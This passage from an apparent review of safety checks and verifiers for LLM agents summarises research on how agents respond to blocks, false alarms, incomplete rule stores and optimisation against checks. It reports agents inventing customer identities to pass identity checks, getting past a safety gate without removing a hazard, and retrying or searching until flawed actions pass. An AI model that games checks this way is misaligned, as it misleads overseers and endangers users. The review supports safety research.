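Binding predictions raised every model's safety score, but GLM and GPT completed noticeably less work. Advice had little consistent effect. Agents asked for it in only 25 to 47 per cent of office runs. They usually changed their next action after receiving it, but Zhao and colleagues found that they switched from an unsafe action to a safe one in at most 20 per cent of cases.

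In the household tasks, the main measure was the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed every safety check. Binding predictions raised this share from 20 to 33 per cent for Gemini, but lowered it from 28 to 21 per cent for GLM and slightly for the other two models.

Qwen showed the same pattern when a different model made the predictions. With predictions from Gemini or DeepSeek, advice lowered Qwen's safety score in office tasks by about five or six points, and the binding version raised it by about three or four.

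### What happens when the predictions are wrong

Zhao and colleagues then altered what the binding check told the agent and the gate. The table shows the office results for Qwen3.5-27B.

| Information used | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Normal verdict with an irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
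| Result of running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The inverted predictions produced a higher safety score than the normal ones. The gate tended to stop actions predicted to be safe and let through those predicted to be risky. Most steps in an office task are harmless, so the agent got little done and had few chances to break a rule. With Gemini, inversion gave a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

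A safety score alone therefore can't show whether a check works, since an agent that was switched off would also score 100.

The version with irrelevant explanations is weaker evidence that content doesn't matter, because it kept the predictor's original judgement of whether the action was risky, and the gate could still act on that judgement. But the agent lost useful guidance on how to revise its action, which probably explains why completion fell by 10.5 points.

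Sandbox results replaced the prediction with evidence of what the action did, but Qwen still broke rules later in its runs. Each test covered one action and only the available safety checks. Accurate evidence can help at least some agents, since sandbox results raised Gemini's safety score to 82.4, from 72.2 with normal predictions, and its completion rose slightly to 89.7.

These results apply only partly to curated stores such as ontologies and rule bases, because all the predictions outside the sandbox results came from neural models, and a curated store would make different mistakes. But scoring safety alone is a problem for any check that can block actions, however good its knowledge is.

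### Predictions that agents ignore or misread

A prediction of no risk can give an agent false confidence. In one of Zhao and colleagues' office runs, an agent was about to file a compliance report and asked for a prediction because the filing was irreversible. The predictor found no violations and gave a risk score of zero. The agent filed the report unchanged, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

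Agents can also follow a warning without removing the hazard. In one household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and the predictor recommended switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow this. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor lowered its risk score to 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, although the strip was still on. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

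Even perfect predictions don't necessarily improve an agent's choices. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models an exact copy of the environment to try actions in. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a room, moving objects with a robot arm and solving box-pushing puzzles. With the copy available, average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

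GPT-5 used the copy in 21 per cent of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7 per cent. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost every task, but its success rate dropped from 35 to 27 per cent. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate actions first, average performance fell on all four kinds of task.

The agents often misread results, repeated the same actions or kept making new plans without progressing. They also tended to simulate one idea and look for confirmation that it would work. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating and comparing several alternatives. There were some clear successes, such as GPT-5's improvement from 77 to 89 per cent on the frozen lake. The experiment tested simulation as a planning aid, so it doesn't show how agents respond to a specific safety warning. The models are also fairly old now.

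### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

An agent may already know that an action is dangerous and still choose it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built three tests from 328 risky situations. First, they described each situation in general terms and asked a model whether the action was risky. Then they showed it the detailed record of the action and asked again. Finally, they put the model in the situation, just before the risky action, and let it choose what to do.

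The nine models recognised more than 98 per cent of the risks in the general descriptions and 60 to 88 per cent in the detailed records. When they had to act, they behaved completely safely in only 5 to 26 per cent of cases, as judged by a language model.

The size of this gap is uncertain. Every correct answer in the first two tests was "yes", so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The situations also came from runs in which agents had already behaved unsafely, so the last test doesn't show how often agents take risks in ordinary work.

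A separate review of each action still helped. Tang and colleagues had the same model turn the run into a general description, criticise the proposed action and ask for a safer one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of safe results rose from 18 per cent with no safety instructions to 55 per cent with instructions and 80 per cent with the reviewer. Its helpfulness was almost the same with the reviewer as with instructions alone. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, most of the improvement came from the first round of criticism.

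In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside three open-weight models. Each model judged whether a forbidden action should go ahead and separately chose between that action and alternatives. Gemma judged the action forbidden but still chose it in all 60 cases, Mistral in 35 and Qwen in 16.

Chen and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity. Changes that strongly pushed a model towards the judgement "block" had little effect on its choice of action. At the standard strength, they had only 1 to 4 per cent of the effect of changes aimed directly at that choice. But when an explicit instruction to block the action was added to the model's input, its preference shifted strongly. An external warning may therefore influence an agent more than the same judgement made internally. The study measured which action each model gave a higher probability,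 so the size of the effect in a complete task is unknown.

*AURA-Eval* (2026) reports that models acted more safely when their written reasoning explicitly assessed the risk. But even when Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning showed the highest level of risk recognition, about half of its actions were unsafe. Unsafe actions most often came from carrying out the request without recognising the risk. New information from a store could help most in those cases.

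### What agents do after a block

Blocking an action doesn't give the agent a permitted way to finish its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this in long conversations between customers and service agents for an airline and a shop. The agents used two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The model that chose each action also checked it, and the agent could revise a rejected action.

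In the shop tasks, the verifier reportedly stopped 94 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking actions, but the agent completed at most 0.6 per cent of the tasks without a violation. The highest such completion rate for any model and set of tasks was 5.3 per cent. Sah and colleagues attribute these low rates mainly to agents failing to find a permitted alternative after a rejection.

Their other results suggest that missed violations also mattered. The agents often invented customer details to get past identity checks. In one run without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. An audit found invented details in 94 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's runs in the shop. The system accepts an action after three rejections, but this happened in only 28 runs in the whole study, so the verifier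 must have approved most of the invented details.

More turns didn't solve the problem. In a separate test in the shop, raising GPT-OSS-20B's limit from 15 to 30 turns increased its overall success rate from 3.2 to 5.2 per cent, and raising the limit to 80 didn't improve it further.

Other agents respond better to a block. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven newer models on artificial tasks with strict rules about the order of tool calls. One version blocked a call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it exactly. Another ended the run after the agent broke the same rule three times.

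The version with warnings improved rule-following for five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 0.60 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two models that already scored well did slightly worse. Agents rarely repeated a blocked call, even though doing so would have worked. Ending the run early worked less well, and three models scored lower than with no enforcement. Elkoussy and Perez say that stopping halfway can itself cause harm. For example, an agent stopped after cancelling a customer's old flight but before booking the new one would leave the customer without a flight.

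A useful explanation can include what the agent should do next. When MENTOR blocks a booking because the agent hasn't checked the distance, it quotes the rule and suggests the exact call that would check it. Anand and colleagues found that agents with other safeguards often repeated blocked calls because they received no such guidance. In one set of tasks, Gemma 4 succeeded in all five attempts on 51 per cent of tasks without a safeguard, 28 to 62 per cent with three other safeguards and 72 per cent with MENTOR. Each figure has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so MENTOR's lead over the best alternative is uncertain. In Wu and colleagues' kitchen tests, explanations also led to fewer wrongly refused tasks than bare rejections.

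For agents that don't follow written advice well, MENTOR can change the probabilities of the model's next words, ruling out the names of forbidden tools and making the names of useful ones more likely. On one benchmark, this raised Llama 3.1's success rate from roughly 5–20 per cent to 30–60 per cent. This method requires access to the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

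An agent could also replace a blocked action with another harmful one. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that this never happened in 31 attempts to revise a plan after safety feedback. With so few attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 9 per cent.

### The cost of checking

Repeated predictions and revisions can make an agent much more expensive to run, because providers usually charge by the token, the unit of text that language models process. In Zhao and colleagues' office tasks, the binding version used about 850,000 tokens per task, 6.3 times the 135,000 used without predictions. In household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many tokens as the version without predictions. Sah and colleagues' agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with verifiers as without them.

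Checks that rely mainly on ordinary programs can be much cheaper. While the agent works, MENTOR needs a language model only for translation. In Anand and colleagues' tests, this translation cost at most 1.2 US cents per task and added negligible delay. Turning the manual into rules is a separate, one-off cost. The researchers used a Claude subscription that cost 100 dollars a month for this step.

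### When most alarms are false

A check can detect almost every bad action and still be wrong most times it raises an alarm. Let π be the share of actions that are bad, d the share of bad actions the check detects, and f the share of good actions it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

In Althoubi's test on shell commands, the check caught 95.8 per cent of bad commands and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of good ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1 per cent are bad. At those rates, the check would flag about 96 of the 100 bad actions and 990 of the 9,900 good ones, so fewer than 9 per cent of its 1,086 alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 per cent.

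*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests predictions of unethical actions, estimates how often a warning would be right if 8 per cent of cases were bad. It calls ignoring how common bad cases are the base-rate fallacy. The 8 per cent figure comes from the share of user requests that are malicious, so it's only a rough guide to how often agents misbehave.

How often a check's alarms are right depends partly on how common bad cases are. The best monitor in *StepShield* (2026) detected 95.4 per cent of bad cases and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of good ones. In the test, 8.1 per cent of cases were bad, so about 60 per cent of its alarms would be right. If only 1 per cent of cases were bad, that would fall to about 15 per cent.

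Real monitors raise many false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39 to 58 per cent of alarms from widely used safety monitors were about safe runs. Formal rules can have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs.

False alarms matter more in long tasks. If a check wrongly flags 10 per cent of good actions and its errors are independent, a run of 20 good actions has an 88 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A system that ended a run at the first alarm would stop most long tasks even if the agent made no mistakes.

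For shell commands, Althoubi suggests blocking an action only when the alarm comes from an exact check, and treating other alarms as warnings. If the exact checks performed as they did in Althoubi's test, they would block 50 of the 100 bad actions and no good ones. The other 1,036 alarms, from the less reliable check of command options, would become warnings. Only about 46 of these would be right, so the agent would have to judge which ones to follow.

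The table compares three possible results. The percentages for how the agent responds to warnings are assumptions.

| Policy | Bad actions stopped, out of 100 | Good actions stopped, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Block after every alarm | 96 | 990 |
| Block after exact alarms; the agent heeds 80% of correct warnings and 5% of false ones | 87 | 50 |
| Block after exact alarms; the agent heeds 90% of all warnings | 91 | 891 |

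If the agent can tell correct warnings from false ones, the combined policy gives up a little safety but avoids most unnecessary stops. But if the agent obeys nearly every warning, the policy is almost as disruptive as blocking everything. This could well happen, since Elkoussy and Perez's agents rarely repeated a blocked call. Their rules were exact, so dropping the call was usually right, but with an unreliable check the same habit would make agents drop acceptable actions too.

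A warning is easier to judge if it includes the evidence behind it. For example, if the agent is warned that an option is missing from a list taken from the manual, it can check the program's own help page. It would be more practical for a person to review only the warnings that the agent can't resolve and that concern actions it couldn't undo than to review every warning. At 30 seconds each, 1,036 warnings would take a person almost nine hours.

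## What the store leaves out or misreads

If the store lacks a fact, misdescribes the situation or is out of date, even a flawless reasoner can approve a bad action without giving the agent or a person a warning to respond to.

### Preconditions that nobody listed

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, pointed out in 1977 that nobody can list everything that must be true for an action to work. This is called the qualification problem. His example was a puzzle about travellers crossing a river by boat. A rowing boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other, and it mustn't leak, but someone can always think of another requirement. Similarly, a car may fail to start because someone has put a potato in the tailpipe.

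People usually assume that nothing unusual is wrong. McCarthy's circumscription is a form of reasoning that lets a program make a similar assumption. In the online version of a 1980 paper, McCarthy (1996) describes the resulting conclusions as conjectures that the program's facts include everything relevant. The program can act on these conjectures at once or first look for facts that might change its plan.

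A check that passes every plan in which it finds no hazard also assumes that the store mentions everything that matters. If the store omits something relevant, the check can pass an unsafe plan.

Even careful experts leave out conditions. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. AI audits found that seven of the papers omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A program can't fill in such assumptions, as expert readers often can without noticing.

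### Side effects that nobody listed

Nobody can list everything that an action changes. This is the ramification problem, which Finger named in 1987. For example, moving a box also moves everything inside it, including a bottle that the robot hasn't seen.

A store can reduce the work by listing only direct effects and deriving the others from state constraints, which are general statements about how facts fit together, such as that an object in a box is wherever the box is. The computer scientist Michael Thielscher defines the ramification problem as handling the indirect effects that follow from such constraints. VIRF, the household-robot system built by Wu and colleagues, similarly derives that a microwave contains metal from the fact that there is a pot inside.

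A constraint doesn't always determine which indirect effect will follow. Suppose every order in a database must belong to an existing customer, and an agent tries to delete a customer who has three orders. The database might delete the orders too, or it might refuse to delete the customer. Both results satisfy the constraint, so the store also needs a causal rule, such as "deleting a customer deletes that customer's orders".

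A check can also get the timing of effects wrong. Thielscher distinguishes steady constraints, which always hold, from stabilising constraints, which an action can briefly break. For example, if someone pours water into one of two connected tanks, the levels take time to become equal. A check that assumes they are equal at once could miss an overflow in the first tank.

### How much a store leaves out

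In *Knowledge Vault* (2014), Dong and colleagues reported that 71 per cent of the people in Freebase, then a major public knowledge graph, had no recorded place of birth, and 75 per cent had no recorded nationality. These figures are old, and Freebase has since closed. Missing side effects are much harder to count than these blank entries, because no complete list exists to compare the store with.

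A written policy lets researchers measure part of the gap. Hong and colleagues wrote an 88-rule policy for agents that work with patient records, then hand-coded checks for 23 of the rules. With these checks, agents never broke any of the 23. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a language model to translate more of the policy and added technical constraints from the earlier team's software. When they replayed the same runs, the larger set of rules blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 runs in which the prompts tried to make the agent break the policy.

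The hand-coded checks' perfect score is therefore weak evidence about the other 65 rules. The larger set may also be too strict for practical use, since it blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Two of the rules that most often blocked actions require the agent to restate which patient it is dealing with and get confirmation before making a change, but an agent could break both and still make the correct change. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy their rules enforced but did not measure whether agents could still do their work.

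*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking, before deploying an agent, that each relevant written requirement has at least one formal rule representing it. This can reveal requirements that were dropped when the written policy was translated into rules, but not requirements that were never written down.

### Scenes described wrongly

A reasoner can have the right rules and still reach the wrong verdict because its description of the scene is wrong. VIRF's best results came from descriptions that a person had verified. If a proof of a hazard needs k facts, and the description gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, then all the facts are right with probability

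qᵏ.

With q = 0.95 and k = 4, this is about 81 per cent, so the check could miss nearly a fifth of such hazards even if every inference is correct.

Wu and colleagues tested how VIRF handles bad descriptions by deliberately adding errors, such as recording one object as both plastic and metal, or a liquid as unknown. VIRF asked a question in every case instead of going ahead. But these errors were visible in the description itself. If the perception system records a steel bowl as ceramic, there is no contradiction to trigger a question.

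For perception, the researchers chose a slow system that listed more objects than a faster alternative and was more than twice as accurate. They argue that missing a real object, such as a bottle of chemicals, is worse than listing one that isn't there, because later checks may correct the false entry. The system took an average of 168 seconds per scene, so someone could move the pot before it finished.

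### Rules translated wrongly

A wrongly translated rule can cause more errors than a wrong scene description, because it can affect every decision that depends on it and not just one situation. In an early test cited by Dantas and colleagues, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was valid in 96.1 per cent of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8 per cent.

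Newer models do better, but results depend heavily on the task. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from real software documents. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,475 logical formulas by computer, wrote several English descriptions of each, and asked five models to recover the formulas. It also tested one model on instructions for a robot. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) had models translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean.

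| What the model translated | Model | Correct on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Software requirements | GPT 5.2, the best of six | 83% |
| Software requirements | GPT 5-mini, the worst of six | 63% |
| Descriptions of computer-generated formulas | Claude Opus 4.7, the best of five | 68% |
| Instructions for a robot | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Mathematical statements | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% each, as judged by GPT-5.2 |

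Exceptions were a particular problem in the software requirements. One requirement allows a person to override a system manually except under two conditions. A typical wrong translation was

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p).

Here a means that a certain control mode is active, e and h are the two exceptional conditions, and p means that the system permits an override. G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The formula requires the system to permit an override when neither exception applies. It does not restrict what the system does when one applies, so a system that always permits an override would satisfy it. The translation also needs a prohibition, such as G((e ∨ h) → ¬p).

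The six models translated this requirement correctly in only 17 per cent of attempts, and in 27 per cent for a rule that the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Many translations of the call rule covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. An agent's rules often contain similar exceptions, such as "give refunds, except after 30 days". A translation that left out the exception would let late refunds through.

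In Bayat and colleagues' test, accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Faults in the English paraphrases also caused some of the errors. People rewrote 29.3 per cent of the paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about 9 to 11 percentage points.

The robot instructions were harder because the model also had to connect ordinary words to specific places and actions. *GinSign* (2025) found a similar problem with an earlier system, Lang2LTL. Lang2LTL got the logical structure right at least 95 per cent of the time, but when it also had to link each term to the right thing in the environment, its accuracy fell to 74 per cent for traffic lights, 59 per cent for search and rescue, and 39 per cent for a warehouse.

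The later steps were much more reliable. Bayat and colleagues' software could build a controller for 97.3 per cent of the correctly translated robot instructions that it supported, and all of these controllers met their specifications.

A formula can be valid and still have the wrong meaning. *PolicyKG* (2026) reports that a language model produced well-formed formulas for 351 of 443 institutional rules, but this figure measures only syntax. Zhang and colleagues built an agent that could test its translations in Lean and revise them. Lean accepted 87.2 per cent of the translations as valid, but only 57.7 per cent also passed a test of meaning by two language models. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real errors. Feedback from Lean helped the agent produce more valid translations, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the test of meaning.

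The newest models may be better than their 83 per cent score suggests. The judge rejected 54 valid translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review these rejections, and the two models found real errors in only four of the translations. This suggests that most of the rejections were the judge's mistakes, although Claude was partly reviewing its own work. Textbook mathematics is usually more precise than a company policy, so the result may not carry over to safety rules.

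People also make translation errors. In the dataset from the *Annals of Mathematics*, AI audits found mistakes in the human translations for 11 of the 50 papers, even though people had already reviewed them.

### Finding a mistranslation

Turning a formal rule back into ordinary language and comparing it with the original can reveal a mistranslation. Bayat and colleagues' system does this and asks the user to confirm the result. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) has a language model make the comparison. The model caught 94.6 per cent of 650 errors that the researchers inserted into access rules, such as a wrong person or a permission that should have been a prohibition. The wrong names had no words in common with the right ones, so subtler errors would probably be harder to catch. A reviewer would have to reread 15.7 per cent of the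 sentences to check everything the model flagged.

Another method is to have two translators work separately and then compare their translations, but both may misread the text in the same way. *FCP* (2026) describes this happening with instructions for a gift-card program. The card has a 500-dollar limit, and anyone who loads at least 100 dollars gets a 5-dollar bonus. The program must reject a load that would take the card over its limit, but the instructions don't specify whether the bonus counts toward the limit.

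Suppose someone loads 495.01 dollars onto an empty card. Read literally, the instructions require the program to accept the load, because the load alone is below the limit. If the bonus counts, the total is 500.01 dollars and the program should reject it. Both translators and the three models that wrote the program counted the bonus, so the system certified three results that were wrong under the literal reading. It had detected the ambiguity in the rule about the limit, but not that the rule about accepting loads also depended on whether the bonus counts.

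The researchers then added another translator and told it to adopt the reading that nobody had chosen. Wherever that reading changed a requirement, the system referred the question to the person who wrote the instructions. It no longer certified any of the three wrong results.

### Stores that go out of date

A correct entry can become false. An update may change what a software command does by default, or a builder may close a corridor that a robot's map shows as open. The check will keep relying on the old entry until someone corrects it. If 2 per cent of the correct entries became false each month and nobody updated them, about 78 per cent of the original correct entries would still be true after a year.

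Facts about the current state, such as whether a door is open, need frequent updates, which sensors or databases can often supply. General rules change less often, but an agent may not notice when they do. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that VIRF's rules are static and suggest that future systems learn new rules from experience and verify them before adding them to the store. They also warn that a rule suited to a North American kitchen may not apply elsewhere, so moving a robot can make its stored rules wrong.

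### Medication checks in hospitals

Studies of hospital drug-ordering software provide long-running evidence about curated stores. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software compares the order with drug information and the patient's record. The studies show how much such a store covers in practice, but they don't show how well it would catch a neural agent's mistakes, because the orders came from people.

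In a national test in the United States, hospital staff enter orders for imaginary patients and record whether the system warns them. Many of the orders are based on ones that have harmed real patients. Classen and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018*, reported these average scores:

| Type of check | 2009 | 2018 |
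|---|---|---|
| Basic, such as allergies and drug interactions | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced, such as checks that use laboratory results or diagnoses | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| All checks | 53.9% | 65.6% |

After nine years of improvement, the systems still missed about a third of the potentially harmful orders. They did worst on checks that depend more on the patient's current condition. Some of the misses may have occurred because hospitals can switch off warnings that staff find unhelpful.

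Clinicians also dismiss many warnings, overriding 52.6 per cent of about 157,000 outpatient medication alerts in one study (Nanji et al., 2014). Reviewers judged about 53 per cent of a sample of these overrides to be appropriate. If the sample was representative, clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want to use formal stores to provide much stronger guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the £59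 million Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal proofs can't provide strong guarantees about the most serious physical threats. A proof applies to a symbolic description of the world, which may be wrong. For example, to prove that a new molecule won't harm people, a verifier would need an adequate model of the human body and accurate data about its current state. Dickson doubts that either will be available, and doesn't expect advances in AI to solve the problem in time.

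Defenders of the approach reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything. It can allow for a wide range of outcomes, as a conservative shield does, and engineers can limit the AI to tasks they already model well, such as balancing a power grid. This is a good answer for narrow systems, but the shield for a car approaching a cliff failed when its model left out wet roads. A model that allowed for brake failure at every step never let the car move.

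Proofs are becoming much easier to obtain. By October 2026, an AI system had produced formal proofs for 40 of the 50 papers in the *Annals of Mathematics* dataset. AI audits also found errors in the human translations, so AI may help people write better models and specifications. But neither a proof nor an audit of the wording can establish how a real road or a real body behaves. Without measurements to support the world model, a guarantee about a water tank is much more credible than one about a new molecule.

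### Abstaining, asking or looking for evidence

A check that detects a gap can abstain, ask a person or look for the missing fact. Abstaining prevents a confident wrong answer but leaves the task unfinished. Asking works well when the person knows the answer, as the author of the gift-card instructions presumably would. But a user may not know whether a bowl is microwave-safe, and frequent questions remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

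Just before an agent acts, BLACKSWAN, the method Oh and Ok tested on AppWorld, lists ways the action could be wrong and looks for evidence of each. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to split a restaurant bill among the people who attended. The agent could confirm the amount and the guest list but still charge someone who had cancelled by message. If it suspects that a guest didn't attend, it can search the messages before requesting any money.

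To find out what makes the method work, the researchers varied how the check's questions are framed and when they are written down. The table shows success rates on difficult AppWorld tasks with the model's thinking mode off.

| Question the check asks | Questions fixed before testing | Questions formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for this action? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

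Looking for ways the action could be wrong helped mainly when the model had to write them down before testing. The researchers argue that if a model chooses its questions while testing, it tends to pick ones it can easily answer.

With three of the four models tested, BLACKSWAN completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as a plain agent but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much. It rejected 54.4 per cent of the actions it checked, compared with 8.4 per cent for ACCORD, a method that approves an action unless it finds a violation. It was more selective about the action that ends a task, rejecting it in 2.9 per cent of successful tasks and 20.7 per cent of failed ones, but it still let that action through in most failed tasks.

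Fresh evidence can correct an outdated fact or supply a missing one, but the language model has to generate the right query. If it doesn't identify a guest's cancellation as a possibility, it may not search the messages. The qualification problem therefore remains, although the model only has to handle one action in one situation rather than list every requirement in advance.

BLACKSWAN also lets an action proceed when it can't confirm or rule out a suspected problem beforehand. This is reasonable for a possible network failure, which the agent can discover by trying, but riskier for an action that nobody can undo. A designer could require the agent to ask a person before taking an action of that kind.

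Some questions can't be answered by checking the environment, such as which of two plausible meanings a user intended. In that case, BLACKSWAN may keep flagging the same doubt about each new proposal. Oh and Ok suggest treating a repeated doubt as a sign that the agent should ask the user.

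## When the agent is optimised against the check

Tests of a check usually measure how many of an agent's accidental mistakes it catches. Althoubi's check on shell commands, for example, assumes that the agent isn't trying to get past it. If the agent gains something by passing, it comes to favour actions that pass, including those with errors the check can't detect. As the detectable errors disappear, a check that catches 95 per cent of accidental errors may catch few of those that remain.

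An agent may revise a rejected action until some version passes. A planner may compare thousands of plans and pick the one that the store scores highest. Developers may train an agent by rewarding it whenever it passes the store's check. These processes can all exploit the store's errors without any intention to deceive, since even a simple search program will find errors that lead to higher scores.

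### Retrying until something passes

Suppose a check misses 5 per cent of flawed actions, and an agent keeps submitting flawed revisions of a rejected plan. If the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 revisions passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A limit of three revisions would reduce this to about 14 per cent.

It is rarely realistic to assume that an agent's attempts to pass a check are independent. A fixed set of rules always returns the same result for the same plan, so an agent gains nothing by resubmitting it. But an agent that reads the reason for each rejection may get better at passing. In every row of the table, the check misses 5 per cent of first attempts on average.

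| How the misses are distributed | Chance that a flawed revision passes within 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Each revision has an independent 5% chance of passing | 64% |
| In a tenth of tasks, each revision has a 50% chance; in the rest, none | 10% |
| In a twentieth of tasks, every revision passes; in the rest, none | 5% |
| The chance starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each revision | 96% |

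Explanations helped several of the systems described earlier finish their tasks safely. They also show the agent what to change, and the agent may remove either the hazard or only the feature that the check detects. For example, the agent that poured water beside a live power strip got past the gate on a later attempt without removing the hazard.

Agents also produce correct revisions. Let c be the chance that a revision is correct, a the chance that the check passes a correct one, and m the chance that it misses a flawed one. If attempts are independent and the agent retries until something passes, the share of accepted actions that are wrong is

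(1 − c)m / ((1 − c)m + ca).

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a law of this form. It implies that the same check is much less trustworthy on hard tasks, where the agent gets fewer revisions right. If the check accepts 5 per cent of wrong actions (m) and 95 per cent of right ones (a), and the agent gets half its revisions right, 5 per cent of accepted actions are wrong. If the agent gets only one in 20 right, half are wrong.

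Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming problems. In their main test, models wrote at least 200 solutions to each problem. The problem's original tests acted as the check, and a much larger set of tests showed which accepted solutions were wrong. Weaker models got more wrong solutions accepted, so some couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they tried. Problems that took more attempts also tended to be harder, and so more likely to end in a wrong solution. When the researchers penalised wrong solutions, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even ignoring the computation each attempt used, and could be zero for a weak model.

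Running an unreliable check several times on the same action and taking a majority vote can cancel out random errors. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from sampling new candidates, which does not cancel them out. But a system that repeats a check until it passes, and keeps only that result, favours passes that occur by chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording how many attempts each pass took.

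### Searching for the plan that the store rates highest

Suppose a planner compares plans that are equally good in reality, and the store's score for each contains a random, normally distributed error. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error in its favour. On average, that score is too high by 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. The error grows even though the store's accuracy stays the same, because the planner acts only on the plan whose score is most inflated.

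Errors in a knowledge graph, rule set or simulator usually follow a pattern, which makes them easier for an optimised agent to find. If a simulated microwave heats food equally well in any container, a planner looking for the fastest way to heat soup has no reason to fetch a glass bowl when a metal pot is closer.

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent plans or practises inside a world model. Researchers call this problem model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it by comparing policies. Let J(π) be the average total reward of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its average total reward in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

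J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

An agent that trusts the model would then choose the policy that is really worse. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large, continuous range of policies. The exceptions are models that rank all the policies exactly as the real environment does, and cases where every policy earns the same reward. The theorem doesn't quantify the agent's loss, which may be very small when the agent confuses two nearly equal policies. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid exploitation, under a looser definition that tolerates small errors.

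*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) includes early examples of optimisation exploiting errors in physics simulators. In these experiments, programs evolved virtual creatures by keeping and varying the most successful ones. One simulator calculated movement in small time steps, using a simple method that worked well at normal speeds but accumulated errors during fast motion. Some creatures evolved to move by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. After the researchers fixed such faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Another simulator saved computing time by estimating how large a time step it could use. Creatures there shrank to a few cells, which made the simulator use large, inaccurate steps.

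### Repairing a model before an agent exploits it

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) aims to correct the world-model errors that an agent would be most likely to exploit. In one example, a world model lets an agent cut through a maze wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. People who judge which of two runs does the task better may prefer the shortcut, which would reinforce the error. *RENEW* instead uses judgements of which run is more realistic.

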